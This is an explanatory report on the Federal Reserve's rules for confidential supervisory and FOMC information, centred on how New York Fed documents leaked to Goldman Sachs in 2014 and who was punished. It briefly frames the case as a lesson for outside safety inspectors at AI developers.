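# Leaks of confidential Federal Reserve information, and what they suggest about inspectors at AI developers

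## What confidential information does the Federal Reserve hold, and who may see it?

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. A seven-seat Board of Governors in Washington writes its rules and oversees the system. Twelve regional Reserve Banks do much of the daily work, including most of the inspection of banks. The one in New York supervises several of the largest firms on Wall Street. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets monetary policy, mainly by raising or lowering a short-term interest rate. All twelve Reserve Bank presidents take part in its meetings, but only the governors and five of the presidents vote at any one time.

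The Fed supervises banks and sets interest rates, and both jobs give it confidential information that others could profit from. In 2014, confidential documents about banks leaked from the New York Fed to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In 2012, details of the FOMC's private deliberations reached clients of Medley Global Advisors, a company that sells investors information and forecasts about government decisions.

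### What examiners learn about banks

Bank regulators employ examiners to inspect banks. Examiners read loan files, board minutes and internal audits, question managers, test how a bank measures its risks, and write up the faults they want it to fix. They often see "proprietary business information and sensitive risk-management materials", as Senator Hagerty (2026) put it in a letter to the heads of the regulators. Federal law requires a bank to open its books to examiners because the government insures its deposits, one bank's failure can bring down others, and a bank's published accounts may show trouble only when it is too late to act.

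That access has stayed broad even as regulators have grown more worried about hackers. In July 2026 the Fed issued a joint statement with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Examiners may now review a bank's most sensitive material on its premises instead of copying it onto agency systems, but they keep access to it throughout an examination. The agencies also promised to tell a bank of any material breach involving supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them (FDIC, 2026).

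The Fed calls the information that comes out of this work confidential supervisory information (CSI). Part 261 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines it, and the Board has changed the definition since the Goldman Sachs leak. The Office of Financial Institution Adjudication's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition*, an administrative law judge's ruling in one of the cases that followed, quotes the 2014 wording. CSI then meant examination reports, confidential reports on a bank's operations and condition, and any information "derived from, related to, or contained in such reports". It also covered any document that the Board, a Reserve Bank, another bank regulator or a supervised bank had prepared, except for papers that a bank wrote for its own business and kept. The Board and the New York Fed had made clear that examiners' internal working papers counted, whether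 or not a bank had seen them.

The *Rules Regarding Availability of Information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, define confidential supervisory information (CSI) as nonpublic information that falls within the bank-examination exemption of the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. The current version of the rules took effect on October 15, 2020. CSI includes whatever the Fed creates or obtains for supervision, investigation or enforcement, and anything derived from or related to that information. Any part of a document that "contains or would reveal" CSI is also CSI, whoever holds the document. For example, if a banker's email repeats an examiner's criticism, that part of the email is CSI. The bank's ordinary business plan is not CSI, although the copy in the Fed's files is.

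The breadth is deliberate. A commenter complained that "related to" was vague, but the Board kept the phrase and replied in its *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) that it knew of no problems with it in practice.

### Who owns it, and whom a bank may tell

All of this belongs to the Board, including the examination report a bank receives about itself. The current rule bars the bank, and anyone else who obtains CSI, from using it for an unauthorized purpose or, with a few exceptions, sharing it without written permission from the Board's General Counsel. Similarly, Fed employees may share nonpublic information only with colleagues who need it for official duties, unless the rules or a specific authorization allow more.

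The exceptions for banks were narrow in 2014 and are wider now.

| Who wants to see a bank's CSI | In 2014 | Since October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's directors, officers and employees | Allowed | Allowed when necessary or appropriate for business purposes |
| Related companies | Parent holding company only | All affiliates, on the same test |
| Outside lawyers and auditors | Allowed, but on the bank's premises and without keeping copies | Allowed when necessary or appropriate for their services |
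| Consultants and other service providers | Written permission from the Fed | Allowed under a written contract and confidentiality agreement, if the work requires it; the bank keeps a record |
| A possible merger partner | Written permission from the Fed | Written permission from the Fed |

*Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* (2013), a guide to the older rules from Community Banking Connections, the Fed's magazine for small banks, warned bankers against telling insurers, potential buyers or most consultants about a supervisory rating without written permission.

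An adviser needs permission to see this information because the bank does not own it and so cannot share it freely. Advisers also tend to work for many banks at once. An investment bank with a dozen banking clients could pass market-sensitive information between them without any of the clients knowing. In 2020 the Board turned down a request to let banks that had been through the same review compare their results, partly because it said competitors could misuse such information.

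The 2020 change would not have made the Goldman Sachs leak lawful. It lets a bank share CSI it lawfully holds with a firm it has hired, but it does not give the firm a right to take papers from the Fed's files or to learn a rating from a Fed employee before the bank does.

### Why the regulators want secrecy

The Federal Reserve wrote in 2020 that the key purpose of the legal privilege protecting examination material is to preserve frank communication between the agency and the banks. The OCC gave the same reason in August 2026, when it told bank chief executives in a bulletin, *Bank Supervision* (2026), that confidentiality is necessary for the candid exchange "that underpins effective supervision".

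An examiner with a legal right to a bank's books still depends on the bank's goodwill. The examiner has to know which document to ask for, and much of what matters, such as a manager's doubts about a loan portfolio or an unflattering draft of an internal review, may never be written down if the people concerned expect it to reach a competitor. A leak does damage even when no one trades on it, since other banks learn that what they tell an examiner may be passed on. Nobody can easily measure this effect, because there is no record of what banks have held back. A second, simpler reason for secrecy is that news of a bad examination could set off a run by depositors.

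Some people question how much information the rules now make confidential. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued in January 2026 that broad CSI designations can hinder the coordination and risk-sharing that make banks safer, according to Dailey's article in Bank Director. Hagerty accepts that confidentiality is useful but has asked the regulators to reform the rules.

In summer 2026, the FDIC and OCC proposed letting banks show confidential supervisory information (CSI) to possible merger partners without case-by-case approval, according to a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). The OCC would allow fewer than three such partners per transaction, and the FDIC three over five years. Both would require confidentiality agreements. Simpson Thacher thought the Fed might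 follow, but as of August 2026 the Fed had made no such proposal.

### Ratings and mergers

Merger partners come up so often because of one piece of CSI, the CAMELS rating. Regulators give each bank this confidential score at the end of an examination, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity, and sensitivity to market risk. Each component gets its own score, and the whole bank gets a composite score.

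A bank that wants to buy another generally needs its regulators' approval, which is harder to get with a weak rating. The "M", for management, matters because a regulator who doubts that managers can run their current bank will hesitate to let them run a larger one. According to the order in the Goldman Sachs case, a client of the firm was considering a merger in 2014 that would have taken it past $50 billion in assets, the point at which stricter regulation began. The client's management rating was an obstacle to approval, and the bank and its adviser at Goldman Sachs decided not to seek approval until regulators delivered the new rating that September.

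A bank in that position that learns its rating early can decide whether to press on, renegotiate or drop the deal before spending more on it. An adviser who knows the rating can bring the chief executive a prepared plan and look better informed than rival advisers. A competing bidder would also like to know, because a bank that cannot get approval poses little competition.

The management score is also the one bankers dislike most. In 2026, the industry urged regulators, who were already planning to rein in the ratings, to consider abolishing that score, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*.

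### What the FOMC keeps to itself

FOMC information is a separate category with its own rules. The Federal Reserve's *Program for Security of FOMC Information* (2025) covers all privileged information, spoken or written, that policymakers and staff acquire in their work for the Committee, including views on policy and the reasons for them, votes, and staff forecasts. The material falls into three classes.

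- Class I is mostly what policymakers themselves think. It includes the policy options under consideration, draft minutes, recordings and transcripts, views on likely future policy, and who said what.
- Class II is mainly the Board staff's economic forecasts and reports on the Fed's dealings in financial markets. It drops to Class III six months after the meeting.
- Class III is background, such as agendas and data sheets.

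Access at every level requires a background check, a strict need to know and yearly training. At each of the eleven Reserve Banks outside New York, only the president, the first vice president and seven others may see Class I papers, plus a few support staff. That makes about a hundred people, not counting support staff, the Board's own staff, anyone with temporary access for a particular briefing, or those at the New York Fed, where the cap does not apply. People who leave the Fed must return their papers and may not disclose anything that is still confidential.

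The Committee announces its decision on the last day of the meeting and publishes minutes three weeks later. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, October 27-28, 2026* (2026), for example, came out on November 18. The minutes summarize the arguments, mostly without naming the speakers. The Committee generally releases transcripts and other confidential papers after about five years, and staff may black out passages that are still sensitive.

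The minutes appear after the decision is public, so their value lies in what they reveal about the next one. The October minutes showed that nearly all officials expected to raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point in December, and that two had suggested a possible half-point increase (ABC News, *Fed minutes*, 2026).

Investors reprice bonds in response to news of this kind. Yields on Treasury securities with maturities of two to ten years rose by around 0.35 percentage points between the summer and September meetings of 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026) attributed part of the rise to a higher expected path for interest rates, explained partly by the Committee's own communications.

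Suppose a trader learns what is in the minutes a day early, and their publication then raises the yield on ten-year Treasury notes by 0.05 percentage points. Bond prices fall when yields rise, and for a ten-year note the percentage fall is about eight times the change in yield. The note would therefore lose about 0.4% of its price, and a $100 million bet against it would make roughly $400,000. Futures contracts allow a bet of that size with a small fraction of the money down. But the trader has to be right about which way the market will move, and a partial or garbled leak may not be enough for that.

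A firm can also profit without trading, by selling the information or by seeming to have it. In a policy on staff contacts with the public, the Federal Reserve asks employees to avoid giving any profit-making firm a "prestige advantage over its competitors".

### People who change sides

The movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees is known as the revolving door. Much of what a former examiner brings to a new employer is legitimate. Someone who has spent years examining banks knows what examiners look for, and a bank may pay for that knowledge as it would for any other skill. Regulators also benefit from hiring people with industry experience. The examiner at the center of the Goldman Sachs leak was hired there partly because the managing director he worked with thought his regulatory expertise would help client banks with merger applications. That managing director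 had himself come from the FDIC.

An examiner who hopes for a job may go easy on a possible future employer. After leaving office, the examiner may take documents along or still have friends with access to them, and the new employer may find it hard to tell the examiner's expertise from confidential information. Many public bodies therefore impose post-employment restrictions, which bar former officials from certain work or employers for a set time.

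The Fed hires outside consultants of its own, who are different from those in the leak cases. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory and Confidential Information (Treatment and Communication)*, an index of its guidance, lists a separate letter on the use of external experts in examinations. These contractors work for the Fed and may see CSI if the Fed's director of supervision authorizes it, but they generally may not see FOMC information. The consultants in the leak cases were outside advisory firms with paying clients who stood to gain from knowing what the Fed knew. Goldman Sachs was advising banks, and Medley was selling research to investors.

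AI developers now face the same question. Some have begun to let outsiders work inside the company to check on safety, and those outsiders may learn things that a rival or an investor would pay to know.

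## How did New York Fed documents reach Goldman Sachs in 2014?

Jason Gross, an employee of the New York Fed, emailed most of the documents to the personal address of his friend Rohit Bansal, a former examiner who had moved to Goldman Sachs in July 2014. Bansal forwarded them to his Goldman account and shared some with more senior bankers. He also passed on a client's new rating, which he learned around the time of a dinner with former colleagues. The leak went on for about two months before a Goldman partner reported it.

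Most of the detail comes from two sets of proceedings. In October 2015 Goldman settled with the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks in the state and set out its findings in a consent order. In August 2016 the Fed brought charges against Joseph Jiampietro, the managing director Bansal worked for, on the same day that it issued its *Order to Cease and Desist* against Goldman. In December 2021 Jennifer Whang, an administrative law judge at the Office of Financial Institution Adjudication, separated the facts both sides in the Jiampietro case accepted from those they disputed. The charges go well beyond her findings and remain allegations. The Fed did not name the client banks, and it called the two that matter most Bank A and Bank B.

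### From examiner to investment banker

Bansal was an examiner at the New York Fed from 2007, according to Courthouse News. He became lead examiner for Bank A, a mid-sized New York bank. In that role he ran a special examination of its enterprise-wide risk management, which is how a bank tracks all its risks together. The Fed had published no standard for this, so he used an internal draft he had helped develop.

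The New York Fed forced him to resign in March 2014, according to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*, which reported the state's findings. He had taken his work BlackBerry overseas without permission and falsified records to make the trip with it look authorized. Years later, the two sides in the Jiampietro case still disagreed about whether the former examiner had resigned or the Fed had dismissed him for poor performance. Whang saw no need to settle that, but she noted credible evidence that he had a history of misconduct and dishonesty as an examiner. She also noted that, by all accounts, neither Goldman nor Jiampietro knew of this history when the firm hired him.

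Bansal applied to Goldman in April. Jiampietro had good reasons to want him. Since joining the firm in 2011, Jiampietro had built a practice advising banks on stress tests and other regulatory matters, but at his 2013 review his managers told him to concentrate on work that brought in more money, such as mergers. The Fed alleged that his ratings that year were in the bottom tenth of Goldman's managing directors. He was advising Bank A, one of his key clients, on a possible merger, and Bansal had led the bank's examinations.

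Jiampietro and Bansal got on well during the hiring process and talked often. According to the Fed's charges, Jiampietro advised Bansal on how to handle his interviews and asked him about regulatory matters. Several executives at Bank A, which Bansal had examined, had a poor opinion of him. Jiampietro told them that Goldman was hiring Bansal but would keep him off the team that dealt with them.

### The restriction notice

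In May 2014 the New York Fed's ethics office gave Bansal a Notice of Post-Employment Restriction, which he signed. Until February 1, 2015, he could not knowingly accept pay "as an employee, officer, director, or consultant" from the bank he had overseen, as Hamblin reported in *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million* (2015). Bansal gave Goldman the notice, but Goldman assigned him to Bank A's business anyway, according to Inquirer Business' *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in 'revolving-door' case*.

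He started on July 21, with more than six months of the restriction left. That day Jiampietro asked him to join an internal call about Bank A, and more work on the bank followed.

Goldman's outside counsel read the notice as restricting only direct dealings with Bank A, which left Bansal free to work on the bank's affairs inside Goldman. The Fed's lawyers accepted that counsel had read the notice this way, but that doesn't mean they agreed with the reading. DFS, however, said the notice specifically forbade Bansal to work on any matter related to the bank, American Banker reported.

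The words Hamblin quoted do not fit either view neatly. They concern who pays Bansal, and Goldman was paying him, so a lawyer could argue that the restriction did not cover his work at Goldman at all. But Goldman was advising Bank A as its client, and a former examiner who prepares that advice is doing much of what a consultant does, whoever pays him. The quoted words also do not distinguish between meeting the client and working on its file at the office. Whang did not decide who was right. Goldman admitted in the state settlement that it lacked adequate procedures for handling restrictions on former government employees.

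### The route from one inbox to another

Gross had worked under Bansal at the New York Fed. Newsday reported that, according to prosecutors, Gross sent confidential information to a friend and former supervisor between July and September 2014. DFS counted about 35 documents, sent on about 20 occasions.

The personal address may have been meant to keep Goldman's name out of the Fed's outgoing mail. But Bansal then forwarded the messages to his work account, where they left a record. The Federal Reserve Board found that Goldman did not monitor its email for documents containing confidential supervisory information (CSI). Some of the papers went from Bansal's account to a partner, a managing director and a vice president, according to the Daily Herald's *Ex-Goldman Sachs worker pleads guilty in New York theft case*.

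None of these people objected sooner, probably in part because people at Goldman were already used to seeing CSI. From 2012 onward, client banks often gave it to Jiampietro without the regulators' permission, which he did not dispute. Yet he had signed client letters acknowledging that Goldman could not receive it that way. He testified that the firm had never trained him on CSI, and DFS also found that Goldman had not trained its staff to recognize and protect it.

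It is less clear how common the habit was. Jiampietro said that dozens of colleagues did the same. Goldman's lawyers told the Fed that clients had supplied such material only "relatively sporadically" over nearly three years. In the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Respondent's Motion in Limine* (2022), Whang said only that others at Goldman had received and used it "at least to some extent". Still, a supervisory document about a client was not an obvious sign of a leak inside the Fed, because the client might have sent it.

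### The Fed's unpublished methods

Bansal arrived as his group was starting a campaign to sell regulatory advice to banks, and in his first week he was drafting parts of the presentations. Two of the subjects were enterprise-wide risk management and model risk management, which is how a bank checks the mathematical models it relies on. On July 24, his fourth day, an analyst at the New York Fed sent him the draft framework for examining enterprise-wide risk management, according to the Fed's charges.

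Bansal emailed parts of it to Jiampietro on August 18. He described them as a request list, a work program and an assessment framework that examiners had used in their targeted reviews. He called them "highly confidential", explained that the Fed had not issued them as guidance, and asked Jiampietro not to distribute them. Jiampietro promised not to and replied that he would review them on a flight to Washington the next day. He later said that he never opened the attachments, which included pages labeled "Restricted-FR" or "Internal-FR".

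Two more documents followed on August 19. One was a survey on model risk that the Fed had told examiners to complete in the fall of 2013. Bansal explained that it gave some idea of what examiners would look for first. Three minutes later, Jiampietro replied that the team should use it "as a guide" for the presentation to Bank B. The other gave results from a survey about stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession. The Fed's charges describe both as surveys of Bank A, so the documents may have contained facts about that bank as well as the Fed's questions.

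The August 21 presentation to Bank B included passages that someone at Goldman had copied or paraphrased from the draft framework and the model risk survey, but apparently nothing from the stress test survey. The same material appeared in at least four other client presentations. One of those was on August 12, six days before Bansal emailed the framework to Jiampietro, so Bansal or someone else at Goldman must already have been using it.

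The framework was valuable because there was nothing public to consult. Jiampietro testified that he was interested in it because he knew of no rulemaking on the subject. A request list lists the papers examiners will ask for, a work program sets out the steps they will take, and an assessment framework sets out how they will judge the results. An adviser with all three could take a client through a practice examination. If the list included minutes in which directors had debated the bank's risk limits, for example, the client could make sure that its directors debated them at the next board meeting and that the minutes recorded the debate.

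This kind of secret can also be sold many times. Any bank planning a merger would want to know how the Fed intended to judge risk management, whereas news about a single bank is useful mainly to that bank and to firms that deal with it. Goldman could show the same pages to client after client until the Fed published the framework or abandoned it.

There was a real chance that the Fed would abandon the draft. Bansal wrote that he was no longer sure where it stood because of "internal politics". A bank that followed Goldman's advice might therefore have spent money to meet a standard that never took effect. An expert witness for the Fed in the Office of Financial Institution Adjudication case also raised the worry that outsiders can misread supervisory material. Bank B could easily have done so, since it was seeing pieces of an unfinished draft that Goldman had reworked for a sales presentation.

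### Examination papers about a client

Bansal also brought Jiampietro paper documents about Bank A. They included examination reports, regulators' assessments, letters that examiners send at the start of an examination, and nonpublic enforcement actions. The documents ended up in what Jiampietro called "a pretty large pile" on the right side of his desk. He testified that Bansal had brought in some documents for him to read when he had time, that he told Bansal to leave them on the desk, and that he never looked at them.

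According to the Fed, Jiampietro asked for these papers in August, when Goldman was helping Bank A prepare a presentation to regulators about a proposed acquisition. Whang could not tell from the record when or how he received them. She also noted that nobody alleged he had used or disclosed their contents.

Bank A would already have had some of this information, since regulators send a bank its final examination report. But at the time the bank needed written permission to show the report to an adviser like Goldman. The Daily Herald reported that the material from Gross included both draft and final memos on examinations. Drafts can reveal which criticisms the examiners argued over or softened before writing to the bank.

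An investment bank that knows exactly what examiners dislike about a client can write a merger application that answers those objections, and it can sell the client help with fixing the faults. The Fed alleged that something like this happened when Bank A hired Goldman for further work on meeting the regulators' recommendations from recent examinations, and that Jiampietro's pay depended partly on the revenue his advice brought in. The charges do not establish that Bank A, already a key client, would have gone elsewhere without the leaked papers.

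### A rating, one night early

In September, Bank A was still waiting for the new management score that its merger plans depended on. Jiampietro had discussed the problem over the summer with Bansal, who thought the bank's only chance of a better score was to meet its regulators before the examination's final meeting and show them everything it had improved. Jiampietro passed this advice to Bank A's chief financial officer, who did not take it.

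On the evening of September 23, Bansal had dinner with former colleagues from the New York Fed. He then emailed Jiampietro that the final meeting was the next day and that it "looks like no upgrade" to the management score. He had also heard that there would be no split rating, meaning that Bank A's regulators would give it the same management score.

Phone records show that Jiampietro and Bansal spoke from 10:40 to 10:50 that night, and that within a minute of hanging up Jiampietro called Bank A's chief financial officer and talked with him for 61 minutes. In the first call, Jiampietro confirmed which score Bansal meant. The next day he told colleagues at Goldman, including his supervisor, Scott Romanoff, and they discussed how to approach his meeting with Bank A's chief executive later that day.

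Jiampietro denied telling the chief financial officer about the rating. He said they had more likely discussed the coming meeting with the regulators, which needed a long conversation. Whang did not find it credible that he had placed the call seconds after hearing the rating and then talked for an hour without mentioning it. Her account includes no recording or note of the call, so this is an inference from the timing, although a strong one. Jiampietro also argued that his colleagues already knew the rating and how likely it was to change. Whang answered that predicting the result is different from knowing it, and that they could not yet have heard the result from Bank A.

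The news was valuable for only a few hours, because regulators were about to give it to Bank A themselves. Jiampietro still had time to plan for his meeting with the chief executive. If he did tell the chief financial officer, Bank A also had a night to prepare its response to the regulators. By then it was too late to change the score. But if Bansal had learned in August that the examiners were leaning against an upgrade, Bank A might have reconsidered the early meeting he had recommended, and the leak could have affected the score.

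### How Goldman found out

Goldman discovered the leak on September 26, three days after the dinner. During an internal conference call, Bansal emailed colleagues an analysis of asset ratios that he had obtained from the New York Fed. Romanoff opened the attachment, realized that the bank it described was not a Goldman client, and asked where the analysis had come from. Bansal answered that it was company-specific information from his time at the Board of Governors. Romanoff alerted Goldman's legal and compliance departments.

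The document was an internal Fed analysis of a bank that Goldman did not advise, which seems to have mattered a good deal. Two days earlier, Romanoff had heard a client's confidential rating, and Jiampietro later claimed that everyone believed this information came from lawful sources, the client and the FDIC. Nobody could offer the same explanation for the internal Fed analysis. If Bansal had shared only documents about clients, he might have continued for longer.

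Goldman's investigators interviewed both men. Jiampietro told them about the papers Bansal had given him, and they found the pile on his desk. On October 3 the firm dismissed both, Jiampietro for failing to report that he had confidential information he should not have had. The New York Fed dismissed Gross the same month and referred the matter to federal prosecutors, according to the Federal Reserve Board (2015).

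Goldman later said it had immediately reported the September 26 incident to its compliance team, its regulators and the New York Fed, according to Fortune's *Goldman fires staff for leaking confidential N.Y. Fed information* (2014). In letters to DFS that October and December, its lawyers said that senior legal and compliance managers had known of no earlier unauthorized disclosures of CSI. If so, these managers had also missed the CSI that clients had been giving Goldman's bankers for more than two years.

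The New York Times made the leak public in November 2014, in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Rising Scrutiny as Banks Hire from the Fed*. At the time, lawyers briefed on the matter only suspected that the source was a former colleague still at the New York Fed.

### Which documents came from Gross?

Gross was the main source, but he may not have been the only one. In its charges against Jiampietro, the Fed referred to an unnamed New York Fed analyst who had worked with Bansal. This was almost certainly Gross, whom the Fed had already named as the source when it barred Bansal from banking. But the Fed also alleged that Bansal had kept materials from his own time at the New York Fed and used them at Goldman, against the firm's policy on papers from previous employers.

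The origin of the September 26 analysis is especially unclear. Bansal told Romanoff that it dated from his own time at the Fed. According to HousingWire's *Goldman bankers fired after leaking confidential Fed info*, which drew on a Businessweek article, he forwarded an email from Gross that day. Both accounts could be true if Gross had sent him an old document. Alternatively, Bansal may have been protecting his friend.

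| What leaked | When it reached Bansal's colleagues | Where Bansal apparently got it | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft framework for examining risk management | By August 12; emailed to Jiampietro on August 18 | New York Fed analyst, on July 24, according to the charges; Bansal had also used it as an examiner | At least five client presentations |
| Model risk survey | August 19 | New York Fed analyst, according to the charges | Presentation to Bank B |
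| Stress test survey | August 19 | New York Fed analyst, according to the charges | None shown |
| Paper files on Bank A | Unclear | New York Fed analyst, according to the charges | None shown |
| Bank A's management score | September 23 | Unclear; he emailed after a dinner with former colleagues | Shared within Goldman and, the judge inferred, with Bank A |
| Asset ratio analysis of another bank | September 26 | Gross, according to HousingWire; his own time at the Fed, according to Bansal | Circulated on a call, which exposed the leak |

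The draft framework is the item Bansal could most easily have kept, since he had worked on it and used it to examine Bank A. The management score is the only item in the table that did not exist when he left the New York Fed in March, so someone who knew the result of the latest examination must have told him or someone he spoke to. The judge's account does not identify that person.

### Did Jiampietro ask for the material, and did he read it?

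The Fed alleged that Jiampietro instigated the leaks. It said he asked Bansal for the draft framework, the surveys, the papers on Bank A and the advance word on its rating, and that Bansal then went to his contact at the New York Fed. Jiampietro denied ever asking Bansal to obtain any CSI.

The allegation depends heavily on Bansal's testimony, and there were some reasons to doubt him. He had admitted to stealing the information and, according to the state, had falsified records at his previous job. He had also agreed to cooperate with the Fed's investigation as part of his own settlement, and he had an interest in sharing the blame. Jiampietro called his testimony "demonstrably false", while the Fed's lawyers said it was credible and supported by other evidence. Whang gave it no weight in her findings and left the dispute for a hearing.

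The evidence about what Jiampietro read is better, though it varies by document. His reply to the August 18 email shows that he had read it, so he knew that Bansal had brought over confidential Fed material. His instruction to use the model risk survey "as a guide" is weaker evidence that he had read the survey, because he had only three minutes to open and read it, and he said he was reacting to the subject line, "Fed MRM Fall 2013 Survey". In Jiampietro's 2013 review, a colleague had complained that he rarely looked at work on time and sometimes saw it for the first time in front of the client, which makes it easier to believe that he was careless. Whang treated the question as open.

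He also appears to have reviewed and approved the draft presentation to Bank B while it contained the Fed's material. His team had partly reworked the text by then, and the Fed had not shown that he recognized it. He conceded that "alarm bells" would have gone off if he had seen the papers on his desk. This supports his claim that he never looked at them, or at least gives him a reason to make it.

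Jiampietro has no such defense about the rating. He knew from his time at the FDIC that CAMELS ratings were confidential, he checked what Bansal meant, and he admitted telling his colleagues. He testified that he did not know, ask or care how Bansal had found out. So even by his own account, he twice received information he had reason to know was confidential, on August 18 and September 23, and did not ask where it came from. His 2013 review had already warned him to protect sensitive information and not to email regulatory orders around.

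A hearing on the remaining issues was due to begin on March 21, 2022. In April the Federal Reserve Board (2022) announced that Jiampietro had agreed to a permanent ban from banking, which ended the case. American Banker reported that he neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The settlement did not resolve whether he had asked Bansal for the documents.

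## Who was punished for the Goldman Sachs leak, and on what legal ground?

Gross, Bansal, Jiampietro and Goldman Sachs were all penalized, though nobody went to prison. Gross and Bansal pleaded guilty to stealing government property, a misdemeanor. In 2022 a federal appeals court cast doubt on that charge in a case about another agency's confidential information. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State and $36.3 million to the Fed. Jiampietro fought the Fed for more than five years before accepting a permanent ban from banking.

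### The guilty pleas

Gross pleaded guilty on November 4, 2015, and Bansal the next day, the Federal Reserve Board announced. They were charged under section 641 of the federal criminal code, which covers stealing a government record or "thing of value", or passing it on without authority. The crime is a felony with up to ten years in prison if the property is worth more than $1,000, and otherwise a misdemeanor with up to one year. Both men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor, which treated the documents as worth $1,000 at most. Prosecutors often accept a lesser charge in return for a plea, so this may not have been anyone's real estimate.

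Both men received probation and community service. Gross was also fined $2,000 and Bansal $5,000. The judge considered the documents "innocuous". That is easier to accept if the main worry is insider trading, because the Fed's charges against Jiampietro describe no trades and a draft examination framework would be unlikely to move a share price. But Goldman had used that framework to look for business, and the Fed was mainly concerned that banks would stop being candid with examiners. The most sensitive item, Bank A's management score, may not have come from Gross.

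Being barred from banking hurt the two men more than their fines did. Bansal agreed to a permanent ban on the day of his plea. Gross's plea agreement barred him too, and federal law automatically bars anyone convicted of a crime of dishonesty or breach of trust from working for an insured bank or its holding company. A New York Fed lawyer warned Gross in a letter, *Criminal Conviction* (Greene, 2016), that breaking this ban could bring fines of up to $1 million a day or five years in prison.

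However, the automatic ban does not cover the non-bank subsidiaries of a bank holding company unless a regulator takes further action. Goldman, Sachs & Co., where Gross's documents ended up, was one of those subsidiaries, so the automatic ban alone would not have stopped Gross from taking a job there.

### Why New York State had a claim

DFS, the state's bank regulator, settled with Goldman on October 28, 2015, a week before the pleas. DFS had its own claim because the files taken from the New York Fed contained its confidential information. In its consent order, as the Office of Financial Institution Adjudication quotes it, DFS accused Bansal of "criminal theft" of its CSI. Hamblin identified the state law involved as section 36(10) of the New York Banking Law.

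A Reserve Bank has confidential state information because the state and the Fed can both supervise a state-chartered bank. The two regulators share reports and examination work so that the bank doesn't have to go through everything twice. Once DFS has shared a report, it depends on the New York Fed's hiring, access rules and monitoring to keep the report secret. DFS could not discipline Gross, who worked for the New York Fed, but it could act against Goldman, which owned a bank with a New York charter.

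Goldman had to admit that it failed to supervise Bansal, Courthouse News reported. Anthony Albanese, the acting head of DFS, said the case showed the need for "strong controls and policies" on employees' conflicts of interest and confidential regulatory information, according to Fox Business' *Goldman Sachs To Pay $50 Milion Fine To NY Regulator*.

For three years, Goldman also could not accept new consulting work that required DFS to authorize the disclosure of confidential information to the firm. The restriction targeted the business that had used the stolen papers, but it was fairly narrow because Goldman could still advise banks on mergers, and on regulatory questions that did not require confidential DFS information.

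### What the Fed required of Goldman

The Federal Reserve Board's settlement with Goldman followed on August 2, 2016, on a different legal ground from the state's. The Board relied on its power to order a banking company to stop unsafe or unsound practices, and faulted Goldman for lacking policies to detect or prevent the misuse of CSI. It described Bansal's conduct as criminal theft, but also said that Goldman staff had improperly used CSI in presentations meant to win clients.

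Along with the $36.3 million penalty, the order set out a program of controls:

- Within 30 days, the board of directors had to appoint a committee of senior managers to oversee compliance. The committee would meet quarterly and report to the Fed every year.
- Within 90 days, Goldman had to submit a plan for identifying and controlling CSI, including monitoring employees' email for it.
- Goldman had to train the relevant staff at least once a year and give them a procedure for reporting misuse.
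- It had to make any CSI it had obtained without permission inaccessible to its staff, and certify that it had done so.
- It could not rehire, even as a consultant, anyone who had taken part in the misconduct, been disciplined for it and left the firm.

Email monitoring addressed the leak most directly, because Bansal had forwarded Gross's messages to his Goldman account. It would not have caught the paper files on Jiampietro's desk or a rating passed on by telephone. It might also lead future leakers to avoid the firm's email.

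In return, the Fed agreed to take no further action against Goldman over the conduct it knew about. It kept the right to pursue individuals, and Goldman had to help it do so. The Fed ended the order in 2021.

### The case against Jiampietro

The Fed wanted to ban Jiampietro from banking and fine him $337,500. The case was administrative, so the Fed only had to show that its allegations were more likely true than not.

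A different judge ruled partly in the Fed's favor in June 2017. The two sides then gave up their right to a hearing on the remaining facts, and that November the judge sent the Board a recommended decision. The Board threw it out in September 2018 because the Supreme Court had held that June, in *Lucia v. SEC*, that administrative law judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers whom the agency's staff could not appoint. The case had to start again because of how the first judge had been appointed. It reached Whang in early 2020, and she ruled in December 2021.

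Jiampietro argued that the Fed's secrecy rule did not cover stolen information, because it applied to CSI "made available under this section" and nobody at the Fed had made any available to him. Whang compared three neighboring provisions. Two restricted people "to whom the information is made available", while the third, which the Fed accused him of breaking, restricted "any person in possession of such information". She concluded that the difference was deliberate, and that it would make no sense to bind people who receive CSI lawfully but let people who obtain it illicitly use it freely.

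Her second reason is stronger than her first. Jiampietro's reading was at least possible, because "such information" in the third provision refers back to information "made available under this section". But it would have required secrecy from a banker who asked the Fed for a document while exempting one who got the same document from a thief. The current rule covers anyone who obtains confidential supervisory information, which leaves less room for his argument.

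Whang also held that a person can break the rule without knowing that the use or disclosure is unauthorized. It is enough that the person has reason to notice signs that the information is sensitive, nonpublic and a regulator's property. She left room for an exception for someone who uses information in good faith after it has passed through several hands and no longer looks like CSI.

On a third point, she agreed with Jiampietro that merely receiving CSI does not violate the rule; the person must also use or disclose it. Otherwise, Bansal could have put any colleague in violation by emailing them CSI.

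These holdings led to different results for different documents. Jiampietro broke the rule when he passed on Bank A's rating, since he admitted telling his colleagues and they had no permission to hear it. The Fed had not proved that he directed anyone to use the draft framework or recognized it in the presentation, but Whang still found that he had breached his duty of care to Goldman by neither questioning nor reporting the email that came with it. The pile of documents on his desk did not amount to misconduct on the evidence so far, because it was unclear whether he knew what was in it.

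Jiampietro had argued that he owed Goldman only the limited duties of an ordinary employee. Whang called this "naked gamesmanship", and the argument failed because he had already told a Delaware court under oath that he was an officer of the firm, when he was trying to make Goldman pay his legal fees.

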